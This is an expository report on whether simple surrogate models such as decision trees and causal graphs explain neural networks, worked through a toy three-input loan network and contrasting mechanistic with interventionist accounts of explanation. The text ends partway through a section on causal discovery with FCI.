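# Explaining a neural network with a simpler model: mechanistic and interventionist accounts

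## Black boxes, surrogate models and two accounts of explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Banks use such programs to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Often nobody, including the developers, can say in ordinary terms why a given input leads to a given output. A common response is to build a much simpler model that behaves like the network, such as a short list of if-then rules, and to offer it as an account of how the network works. The simpler model is called a surrogate model, and the trained network is called the target model or, by many authors, a black box.

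Whether a surrogate explains anything depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have developed rival accounts of that. On the mechanistic account, explaining a phenomenon means showing how organised parts produce it. On the interventionist account, it means saying how the phenomenon would have differed if something else had been changed. Philosophers developed both accounts for the natural sciences, well before anyone applied them to surrogates.

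The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, gives people some legal claim to an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions about them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) notes that legal scholars disagreed about the scope of this claim, and says that the claim would remain a "dead letter" without technology that can explain black boxes.

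### A network small enough to follow

A toy loan network will serve for the worked examples. Three yes/no inputs describe an applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: x1 (high income), x2 (low debt) and x3 (stable job). They feed one hidden unit, so called because it sits between the inputs and the output, which computes

h = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 1).

The network approves the loan if h is at least 1 and refuses it otherwise. There are only eight possible applicants.

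| x1 (high income) | x2 (low debt) | x3 (stable job) | h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |

Only the four applicants with at least two favourable answers get the loan. The hidden unit's value, h, is 2 for the applicant with three favourable answers and 1 for those with two, but the decision is the same in both cases.

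This network is not a black box. It has three weights, each equal to 1, and a constant of −1, so a reader can redo the whole calculation by hand. Networks in practical use mostly repeat the same sort of step, a weighted sum followed by a simple cut-off, across thousands or millions of units arranged in layers. Anyone who has the weights can still reproduce every output, but a list of a million multiplications is too long to follow. The intermediate results are also unlabelled. A unit deep inside a large network receives sums of sums of the inputs, and nothing marks it as counting favourable answers or doing anything else a loan officer would recognise.

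Secrecy is a separate obstacle. The company Northpointe treated the workings of COMPAS, its score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as a trade secret. Publishing a complicated model would end the secrecy without making the model easier to understand. Guidotti and colleagues define a black box as a function whose reasoning humans cannot follow and whose outcome gives no clue to why it came out as it did. By this definition, a network can be a black box even if every weight is known. Their survey describes an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Reading the weights one by one would not have revealed the snow's influence, although it was encoded in them.

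A request for an explanation must also specify what is to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) distinguishes a particular output, the function that maps every input to its output, and the model that computes this function. If the network refuses an applicant with a high income, high debt and no stable job, she may ask about that one output. As Räz points out, she may want to know why the network refused her rather than approving her, and which inputs close to hers would have led to approval. In her case, either low debt or a stable job would have been enough.

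Someone who wants to understand the input-output function needs an account of all eight rows, including why one favourable answer is never enough. Understanding the internal computation requires the steps from inputs to decision: add the three inputs, subtract 1, replace a negative result with 0, and compare with 1.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. A second network could have three hidden units, one for each pair of inputs: max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), max(0, x1 + x3 − 1) and max(0, x2 + x3 − 1). It approves the loan if any of these units reaches 1. Its decisions match every row of the table above, but no unit adds up all three inputs. An explanation of the table could therefore be equally good for both networks, while an explanation of the internal computation could be right for at most one of them.

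A model's inner workings can matter to people subject to its decisions as well as to engineers. Räz disputes the claim that these people have no interest in the workings. He argues that they may not want the workings explained but may still want an explanation of their own result that draws on them, because this can reveal things that feeding inputs to the model from outside cannot.

### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

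Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the few models that the field accepts as understandable. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, with an answer at the end of each path. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually gauge a model's complexity by its size, such as the depth of a tree, the number of conditions in a rule or the number of non-zero weights. Even a decision tree can be about as hard to understand as the network it replaced if it is very deep.

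To make a surrogate, a researcher runs the target model on a collection of inputs, records the outputs and searches for a simple model that reproduces them. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the target model on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues compute it the same way as accuracy, except that the target model's outputs take the place of the true answers. The accuracy of a loan model might depend on whether borrowers repaid, but if a network makes terrible decisions, a surrogate that makes all the same decisions still has perfect fidelity.

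Suppose someone proposes the rule "approve exactly those applicants who have a high income". The rule differs from the loan network in two rows: it approves the applicant whose only favourable answer is income, and it refuses the applicant who has low debt and a stable job but no high income. Counting each of the eight rows once, its fidelity is therefore 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. The rule "approve if at least two of the three answers are yes" scores 8 out of 8. If a bank's files contained no applicants of the two types on which the income rule and the network differ, the income rule would have a fidelity of 100 per cent on those files but would still be an incorrect description of the network.

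The income rule and the two-of-three rule are both global surrogates, meant to cover every input. A local surrogate covers a single output, or the inputs close to it. For the applicant with a high income, low debt and no stable job, a local surrogate might be the rule "high income and low debt, therefore approve". This rule is always correct within its range, because the network approves everyone with a high income and low debt, whatever their job. Read as a global rule that refuses everybody else, it rejects two of the four applicants the network approves, and its fidelity falls to 75 per cent, the same as the income rule's. A local surrogate can therefore be correct about one applicant but a poor guide to the network's general policy.

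Fidelity concerns only outputs. Faithfulness is how far the surrogate's internal steps correspond to those the target model carries out. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for example, uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model's internal workings, which this report calls faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) collected about a dozen overlapping terms, including "trustworthy", "descriptive" and "transparency", and found no consistent formal definition behind them. They informally define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

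Jacovi and Goldberg's main worry is that people mistake plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to humans, for faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because it gives the judge confidence in a description of some other process. For the same reason, they want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also think it unhelpful to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and they would rather measure when it is faithful enough for a given use.

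The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged researchers to avoid the difficulty by training an understandable model for the task from the start, instead of using a surrogate. Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of this approach, at least as a guarantee, because someone still has to check the claim that a model is inherently interpretable. It also comes too late for people affected by the decisions of a network already in use.

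### Explaining by showing the parts at work

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical view was that explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature and the circumstances. In a 1984 book, Wesley Salmon proposed instead that an explanation places the event in the causal structure of the world. He distinguished etiological explanations, which trace the causes that led up to the event, from constitutive explanations, which describe the causal structure inside the thing whose behavior is being explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates both with a balloon that swells when heated. The etiological explanation is the rise in temperature, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster on average and so strike the skin with greater force.

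Salmon worked mainly on etiological explanation. A group of philosophers called the new mechanists took up the constitutive kind. Their best-known statement, *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000), defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules that cross a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, crossing and binding are activities. Organisation also matters, because the molecules would not reach the second cell if the two cells were too far apart.

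Machamer and colleagues emphasised activities as a deliberate departure from Salmon, who had come to analyse causal interactions as exchanges of conserved physical quantities such as energy. They allowed that some interactions in fundamental physics might consist only of such exchanges, but thought that Salmon's analysis leaves out most of what a biologist knows about how one stage brings about the next. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, they want to know how A produces B and how B produces C, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can specify a definite activity that does this.

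In 2005, Bechtel and Abrahamsen defined a mechanism slightly differently, as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, the operations of those parts, and their organisation. Later writers dropped the requirement of a function, along with Machamer and colleagues' requirement of regular change, to include mechanisms that serve no purpose or work only once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many now accept a minimal definition, which suits this report: a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon.

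The loan network fits this definition. Its parts are the inputs, the hidden unit and the final comparison; its activities are adding, cutting off at zero and comparing; and its organisation is the order in which each part feeds the next. Machamer and colleagues confined their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and left other fields open, so applying their view to artificial networks extends it. The extension is natural, but the parts of a large network are harder to identify than those of a nerve cell, which a biologist can see. The network's single units are easy to list, but it is far from obvious that they are the parts that matter.

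Mechanists also hold that a correct statement of inputs and outputs does not describe a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomised trial that shows that a drug brings about recovery but not how. "The network approves anyone with two favourable answers" seems to be a statement of this type.

### Explaining by saying what would change

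The interventionist account starts from an idea that experimenters find natural, that if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way is a means of changing the second. James Woodward (1997) built a theory of explanation on this idea. He argued that a good explanation shows both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed if the conditions cited in the explanation had been different, and so answers what-if questions.

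A barometer shows why the words "in the right way" matter. Its reading falls before a storm, so anyone who watches it can predict storms quite well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, so the pressure belongs in the explanation. Pushing the needle is an intervention on the reading, meaning a change to one variable that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a change that fails this test, in which an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because being treated raises their spirits. Giving the drug affected recovery, but not through the drug's chemistry, so it was not an intervention on the chemistry. An intervention doesn't have to be a human action. Any process that meets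 the causal conditions counts, so the account can also cover the moon's effect on the tides.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the mathematics in which most of this literature is now written. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines a structural causal model, there under the name of structural equation model, by four ingredients:

- a set U of background variables, which represent factors outside the model;
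- a set V of variables that the model does account for;
- for each variable in V, a function that fixes its value from its direct causes, known as its parents;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Authors often write the functions with ":=" instead of "=". In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), the sign means that the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse, which is a stronger claim than that the two are correlated.

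Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x). The intervention replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) gives the probabilities of Y in the altered model. These can differ from P(Y | X = x), the probabilities of Y among cases in the original model where X equals x.

Two equations are enough to show the difference. Let the three inputs of the loan network be the background variables, and let d be the decision, with 1 for approval:

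h := max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 1)

d := 1 if h ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

An applicant with no favourable answers has h = 0 and d = 0. The intervention do(h = 1) replaces the first equation with h := 1 and keeps the second, so d becomes 1 and the network approves the applicant even though the inputs are still all zero. Now suppose that the eight types of applicant are equally common, so half of them have a high income. Three types have h = 1, and two of these have a high income, so observing that h is 1 raises the probability of a high income from 1/2 to 2/3. Setting h to 1 leaves the probability at 1/2, because the intervention gives no information about the applicant.

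Interventions can also separate models that no amount of watching would separate. Keep the equation for h and replace the one for d by

d := 1 if x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

In this rival model the decision comes directly from the inputs, and h has no effect on it. The two models agree on h and on d for all eight applicants. But if we apply do(h = 0) to the applicant with three favourable answers, the decision changes to refusal in the original model and remains an approval in the rival. The original is right, because the network computes its decision through h. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability makes the same point for linear equations. Given Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, one can substitute the first equation into the second to get Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the solutions unchanged, but only the original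 pair implies that an intervention on Y would change Z.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to this approach. A researcher with access to the weights can set any unit to any value, run the rest of the network and observe the result. A geologist cannot move a continental plate to test whether doing so causes an earthquake. The hard part is deciding which settings would count as changing something meaningful.

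Writers on structural causal models often call each equation a mechanism, but Machamer and colleagues would want to know which parts and activities underlie it. The two traditions also borrow from each other. Carl Craver, one of the new mechanists, relies on Woodward's theory of causation. We cannot tell from the shared vocabulary whether the traditions offer two kinds of explanation or one.

Both accounts bear on the rule "approve if at least two of the three answers are yes", which has perfect fidelity to the loan network and is far easier to remember than a formula with a cut-off. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations rely on the Model Assumption, according to which two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, perfect fidelity would guarantee faithfulness. They leave the assumption's validity open, but the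 network with one hidden unit for each pair of inputs refutes it, at least if doing different sums in a different order counts as different reasoning. The two-of-three rule fits that network's decisions perfectly too. This leaves the question of whether a simpler model that gives the same decisions as a network has explained how the network reaches them.

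## Decision trees fitted to a network's outputs

Researchers have been extracting decision trees from neural networks since the 1990s. A split is a question in the tree that divides the inputs reaching it into groups, and a leaf is an end point. Most extraction methods use only the network's outputs, so they are a good test of how much can be learned from outputs about how a network works.

### Growing the tree

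A researcher first needs inputs, which may come from the network's training data or from a program that generates artificial ones. The researcher then runs the network on each input to get the label that the tree has to reproduce. Training a tree on real loan repayments would require waiting for borrowers to repay or default, but the researcher can use the network to score any number of invented applicants.

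The next step is to choose the splits. Most methods do this greedily: they take the split that helps most at the moment and never revise it. A common measure of how much a split helps is Gini impurity. If the network approves a share p of the applicants in a group, the group's impurity is

1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This is 0 when everyone in the group gets the same decision and 0.5 when the network approves exactly half of them.

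If a dataset contains each of the eight types of loan applicant once, the network approves four of them, so the impurity is 0.5. A split on x1 separates the four applicants with a high income from the four without. The network approves three in the first group and one in the second, so both groups have an impurity of 0.375, and the split lowers the average impurity by 0.125. Splits on x2 and x3 lower it by the same amount, so the program has to break the tie, perhaps by choosing whichever column comes first in the file.

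Suppose the algorithm splits on x1. Within each group x2 and x3 tie again, and suppose it picks x2 both times. The network approves every applicant with both a high income and low debt and refuses every applicant with neither, so those two branches end. The other two branches each need a split on x3. The tree has five splits and six leaves, and it matches the network on all eight inputs.

Growth stops here because every leaf contains only one decision. With a realistic network, the tree would usually become far too large to read before that happened, so the researcher limits its depth or number of splits. A limit of one split would leave "approve if x1 = 1", the income rule from the previous section. The researcher can also avoid greedy search. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers that find the best possible tree under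 a size limit can build surrogates directly if the researcher replaces the true labels with the target model's outputs.

The last step is to measure fidelity. Let f be the target model, T the tree and P a probability distribution over inputs. Then

fidelity = Pr[T(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from P.

In practice researchers estimate this from N test inputs as

(1/N) Σ 1[T(x) = f(x)],

where the sum runs over the test inputs and 1[…] is 1 when the two models agree and 0 when they don't.

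Fidelity depends on P. The one-split tree gets two types of applicant wrong, (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), so if they make up a share q of applicants drawn from P, its fidelity is 1 − q. Most researchers use held-out real data for P, but some use artificial inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which is about copying tree-based models by querying them, measures agreement both on a test set and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and reports the same trends for both. For local surrogates, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses artificial inputs generated around the case being explained.

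### TREPAN, model extraction and soft trees

Ordinary tree-building runs short of data. Each split divides the examples, so the choices near the bottom of a tree rest on very few of them. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dealt with this by querying the network whenever their program, TREPAN, needed more examples. Before choosing any split, TREPAN gathered at least 1,000 inputs, adding generated ones that satisfied all the conditions on the path down to that point. It generated them by drawing each feature separately, at the frequencies found in the training data. It also grew the tree where growth promised the most, by expanding the node with the highest value of

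(share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node).

A branch ended when a statistical test gave enough confidence that nearly all inputs reaching it had the same output, and the whole tree could have at most 15 splits.

TREPAN could test several conditions in one split, using an m-of-n split, which checks whether at least m of n conditions hold. The program started from the best single-feature split and added conditions one at a time, each time either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For the loan network, it could go from "high income" to "at least two of high income and low debt" and then to "at least two of high income, low debt and stable job". This last split is the two-of-three rule, and a tree with only that split has perfect fidelity.

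Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four real datasets. For comparison they trained trees directly on the data with a standard program called C4.5.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
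| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were smaller than the directly trained ones and more accurate on every task. Split counts slightly understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, since one m-of-n split can list many features. Even on the heart data, the tree and the network disagreed about roughly one patient in 17.

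Two decades later, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) introduced a different way to generate inputs. The program fitted a probability distribution made of overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drew new inputs from it. Because the clusters can be placed anywhere, this distribution can preserve some of the links between features that TREPAN loses by sampling each feature separately. At each leaf, the program drew new inputs that met the leaf's conditions, labeled them with the target model and looked for the best split by Gini impurity. Fidelity was measured by F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number with a maximum of 1. For neural networks trained on breast cancer, dermatology and prostate cancer data, the program's trees scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842, while those from CART, a standard tree-building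 program, scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820.

Bastani and colleagues claimed that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs. This is close to the Model Assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, which holds that models making the same predictions reason in the same way. The fidelity scores don't support the claim, because they compare only the outputs of the tree and the model.

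Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made no such claim. They wrote that their tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". Each split in a soft tree multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability of going right:

p(x) = σ(x·w + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree takes its answer from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton trained all the splits together, on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions.

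On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21 per cent of the test images correctly. A soft tree eight levels deep reached 94.45 per cent when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76 per cent when trained using the network's outputs. On a dataset of letters, a group of networks reached 95.9 per cent, the directly trained tree 78.0 per cent and the distilled tree 81.0 per cent. The paper doesn't report fidelity, but these accuracies set an upper limit on it. On letters, the accuracies of the networks and the distilled tree differ by 14.9 points, so the two must disagree on at least 14.9 per cent of cases, which means the fidelity was at most 85.1 per cent.

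The explanation of one digit consists of eight splits, each with a weight for every pixel. Frosst and Hinton displayed these weights as images and could interpret some of them. One split, for instance, distinguished 3s from 8s by whether there was ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. They also proposed using the tree in place of the network, which is closer to Rudin's advice to deploy an understandable model than to explaining the original network.

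### Size and exactness in recent work

Fitted trees still involve a trade-off between size and fidelity. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree fitted to a neural network that chooses switching actions for an electricity grid. The tree has 100 leaves and is 18 levels deep, and its first choice of action matches the network's in 78.3 per cent of test states. The network's action is among the tree's top three choices in 99.9 per cent of states. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, matched the network's first choice in only 63.3 per cent of states, despite having 190,628 nodes in total. The paper argues that the tree is more than an approximation, because a few checks near the top account for its dominant behaviour. That makes the tree easier to understand, but the network would have acted differently in more than a fifth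 of the test states.

Guaranteeing agreement on every possible input is much harder than scoring well on a test set. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that even deciding whether one tree always agrees with a given collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid the problem by computing the tree from the network's weights instead of fitting it to outputs. Their method relies on the fact that a unit with a cut-off at zero is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs a weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, so a tree whose splits test whether each unit is on can reproduce the network exactly.

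In the loan network, the test would be whether x1 + x2 + x3 is greater than 1. If so, the hidden unit is on and the network approves. The other network from the previous section, which has a hidden unit for each pair of inputs, would need tests on x1 + x2, x1 + x3 and x2 + x3. The conversion gives different trees for two networks that make identical decisions, which a method based on outputs alone could do only by chance.

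Exact trees are harder to read because every split involves many features at once, and a network with k such units has up to 2^k combinations of on and off. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand and that the method is still difficult to scale to image networks. They use the tree mainly to calculate how much each feature contributed, but a list of these scores explains much less about a network than a readable tree would.

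### Twelve trees for one network

Because of the ties in the loan example, 12 different five-split trees agree perfectly with the network. Any of the three inputs can come first. On each side of that split, either of the two remaining inputs can come next, followed by the last one, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 trees. They differ only in the order in which they test the inputs, and nothing about the network is a reason to prefer one order over another.

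Bastani and colleagues proved that their extracted tree converges to a single tree as the number of samples grows, assuming that no two splits are exactly tied. They consider ties very unlikely in practice, but the loan network has them because its output depends on each input in the same way. In a real network, which of two nearly tied splits ranks higher could change from one random sample to the next.

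Measurements suggest that this happens often. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and measured the share of corresponding nodes that had the same split in two trees. The average was 0.52 with 2,000 samples and 0.67 with 20,000. An older method, which wasted most of its samples at the deeper nodes, scored 0.22 and 0.25. *Approximation Trees* (2018) concludes that what people learn from such a tree may depend more on the sample used to build it than on the target model. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated one tree-extraction procedure 100 times on breast cancer data and found no stable structure, even though people use that procedure to make extraction reproducible.

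The order of a tree's questions affects how important each feature appears. A popular importance score credits each feature with the impurity that its splits remove. In the tree that tests income, then debt, then job, income and debt each get a quarter of the credit and job gets half because it comes last, although the network gives all three the same weight. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, found the same effect in trees trained on ordinary data. They also counted how many different decision functions the near-optimal trees for a dataset represent. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, an average of 12,785 trees represented only 2,135 functions. On data about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented 55.

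Their remedy is to rewrite a tree as a list of sufficient conditions, which is the same for all trees that make the same decisions. The twelve loan trees all become "high income and low debt, or high income and stable job, or low debt and stable job". This removes the arbitrary order and is probably better to show an applicant. But the formula's three pairs look much more like the network with three hidden units than the one with a single unit that adds everything up, so the formula can suggest the wrong computation even though it describes the decisions uniquely.

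A surrogate can also be stable without being faithful to the network. One that refused every applicant would never vary from one sample to the next, but its fidelity to the loan network would be only 50 per cent. *φ-Table* (2025) measured fidelity and stability over 20 repetitions for surrogates that assign a coefficient to each feature. On data about aircraft wing noise and concrete strength, the coefficients were stable but fidelity was only moderate. On California house prices, fidelity was also moderate, but the coefficients varied more than on any other dataset. The paper recommends reporting fidelity and stability together, which seems right for trees as well.

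### What perfect fidelity leaves open

The applicant (1,1,0) has a high income, low debt and no stable job. Four of the twelve trees approve her after testing only income and debt, while the other eight test all three inputs. The network always adds up all three inputs first. If the job entry were blank, those four trees could still reach a decision, but the network could not compute h. All twelve trees have perfect fidelity, but none follows the network's steps, since even the eight that test every input never add them up.

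One can still use the trees to answer what-if questions about the inputs correctly. If this applicant had had high debt, for example, the decision would have been the one in row (1,0,0) of the table, and the trees give the correct decision for every row. They can't be used to answer questions about the hidden unit, such as what would happen if h were set to 0, because they don't contain h. A later section discusses whether correct answers about inputs are enough for an interventionist explanation.

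A perfect score on observed data is worth much less. In a bank's files, x1 might always equal x2, so that everyone with a high income has low debt and everyone else has high debt. The files then contain neither type of applicant that the tree "approve if x1 = 1" gets wrong, so its fidelity on them is 100 per cent. But if the applicant (1,1,0) ran up high debt, the tree would still approve her, while the network would refuse. If an applicant with only a stable job paid off his debt, the tree would still refuse him, while the network would approve. The tree "approve if x2 = 1" also scores 100 per cent on these files, but it gives the opposite answer to the first tree in both cases.

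More data of the same kind would not help, but a different way of generating inputs might. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would produce some applicants with high income and high debt, and the network's labels for them would show that its decision doesn't depend on income alone. The fitted distribution of Bastani and colleagues could easily place one cluster on applicants with high income and low debt and another on those with low income and high debt. It would then generate few mixed cases, and the result might still be the one-split tree. If the final test used held-out applicants from the bank's files, as TREPAN's evaluation did with its own datasets, the one-split tree and the better tree would both score 100 per cent.

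Tools that rely on surrogate trees have the same weakness. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a program that uses a decision tree to answer queries about a black box. Each leaf has a fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as the tree there. The method has to assume that this probability is high, as the paper acknowledges. On the bank's files, both leaves of the one-split tree would have a fidelity of 100 per cent.

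Unusually, Bastani and colleagues checked some of the tree's what-if answers against the target model. For example, they asked whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted diabetes risk of smokers aged 41 or over. They checked four questions for the diabetes model, some of them plain predictions rather than what-ifs, and the tree's answer matched the model's on all four. This is good practice, but four questions are a small sample, and each concerned an average over a group of patients, so errors about individuals could cancel out.

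### Faithful to the model or to the world

Whether a tree's predictions about applicants who never turn up matter depends on what the tree is for. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that researchers who demand a faithful explanation often fail to say whether it should be faithful to the model or to the system that produced the data. He imagines a patient, Jack, whom an algorithm diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack may want to know what in the algorithm led to the diagnosis, or what in his body accounts for the disease. Changing his recorded heart rate and rerunning the algorithm answers the question about the algorithm. It may reveal little about his body, because heart rate could stand in for some unmeasured process, and the altered record might describe a patient who could not exist.

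Watson applies this distinction to a dispute about importance scores. Some researchers vary each feature independently of the others, and critics object that this can force a model to make predictions about impossible cases, such as pregnant men. Watson replies that the two sides are answering different questions. An audit, say of whether an algorithm discriminates by race, investigates the model itself, so it is right to vary the features freely. In scientific discovery, the links between features have to stay in place because they are part of what the scientist wants to understand. Researchers face the same choice when they select inputs for extracting a tree. An auditor of the loan network should include applicants with high income and high debt even if the bank has never seen one.

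The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the diabetes model shows how far the two kinds of faithfulness can diverge. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted a lower risk if they also had a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated diagnoses. This pattern was in both the target model and the data. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor and might have received advice that lowered their risk. The tree was accurate about the model and useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on that model, but it would be a bad guide to preventing diabetes.

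Fidelity measures agreement with the network, including its mistakes, so a tree can also lose fidelity by being right where the network is wrong. This happened with TREPAN on about 6 per cent of the DNA promoter sequences. That figure follows from the accuracies and the fidelity because the task has only two possible answers.

A surrogate with high fidelity to a network can also predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities and found that some matched the network closely but did not reproduce its accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted real outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

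## Structural causal models fitted to a network's behaviour

A decision tree extracted from a network reproduces its outputs, but it does not distinguish features that change the output from features that are only correlated with it. The equations of a structural causal model do, so some researchers use such models as surrogates. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) reviewed 51 publications in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* and found in them the idea that a causal model of a system is already an explanation of it. For a trained network, whether this is true depends on what the causal model describes.

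### Borrowers, decisions and hidden units

A researcher could write down three different causal models for the loan example, all in the same notation.

| Causal model of | Variables | An intervention changes |
|---|---|---|
| the world | income, debt, job, repayment | a borrower's circumstances |
| the network's input-output behaviour | the three answers, the decision | an answer on the application form |
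| the network's internal units | the three answers, h, the decision | the value of h during the calculation |

The first two models can differ on the same feature, as in Watson's distinction between the world and the model. If older applicants are more likely to have stable jobs and to repay their loans, a network that isn't given their ages may favour applicants with stable jobs, even if getting a stable job would not make a borrower more likely to repay. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for learning causal explanations, likewise separates the features a model uses from the features a user should intervene on.

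In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) set out to explain why models make their predictions, but their causal graph describes the survival of Titanic passengers rather than the behaviour of a predictor. They built it by running a causal search on data about 891 passengers, with actual survival as the outcome and no predictor's output among the variables. A decision tree and a popular importance score picked out much the same features, which shows only that those features carry information about survival. Salgado and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses and leave tests of fidelity to a model for future work.

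### A causal graph for an image classifier

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, did put the predictor's output in the graph. They follow Woodward: a feature helps to explain the output if some intervention on it would change the output's distribution. An image classifier computes its output Ŷ from pixels, but a single pixel rarely means anything to a person. They therefore use a much smaller set of readable features, Z, such as "has a curved beak", which people have labelled in each image. They assume that

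Ŷ ≈ g(Z̃1, …, Z̃s, ε),

where g is typically simpler than the network, ε is a random error and each Z̃ is a high-level feature that depends on the pixels. Z contains only those high-level features for which labels exist. Since the network itself involves no chance, ε has to stand for whatever the features leave out.

Sani and colleagues use an algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) to find out which features affect the network's output, Ŷ. FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge if the two variables are statistically independent, either outright or once some of the others are held fixed. It then works out the direction of some of the remaining edges. Suppose A and C each share an edge with B but not with each other. If B was not one of the variables held fixed to make A and C independent, then B cannot be a cause of either, so FCI puts arrowheads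 pointing into B. Sani and colleagues add the background knowledge that Ŷ cannot cause anything in the image. The resulting graph summarises every causal structure that fits the same pattern of independence.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | the feature is a cause of the output |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | the feature is not a cause; it shares an unmeasured common cause with the output |
| Z o→ Ŷ | the feature is a cause, or there is an unmeasured common cause, or both |
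| no edge | the two are independent once some set of measured variables is held fixed |

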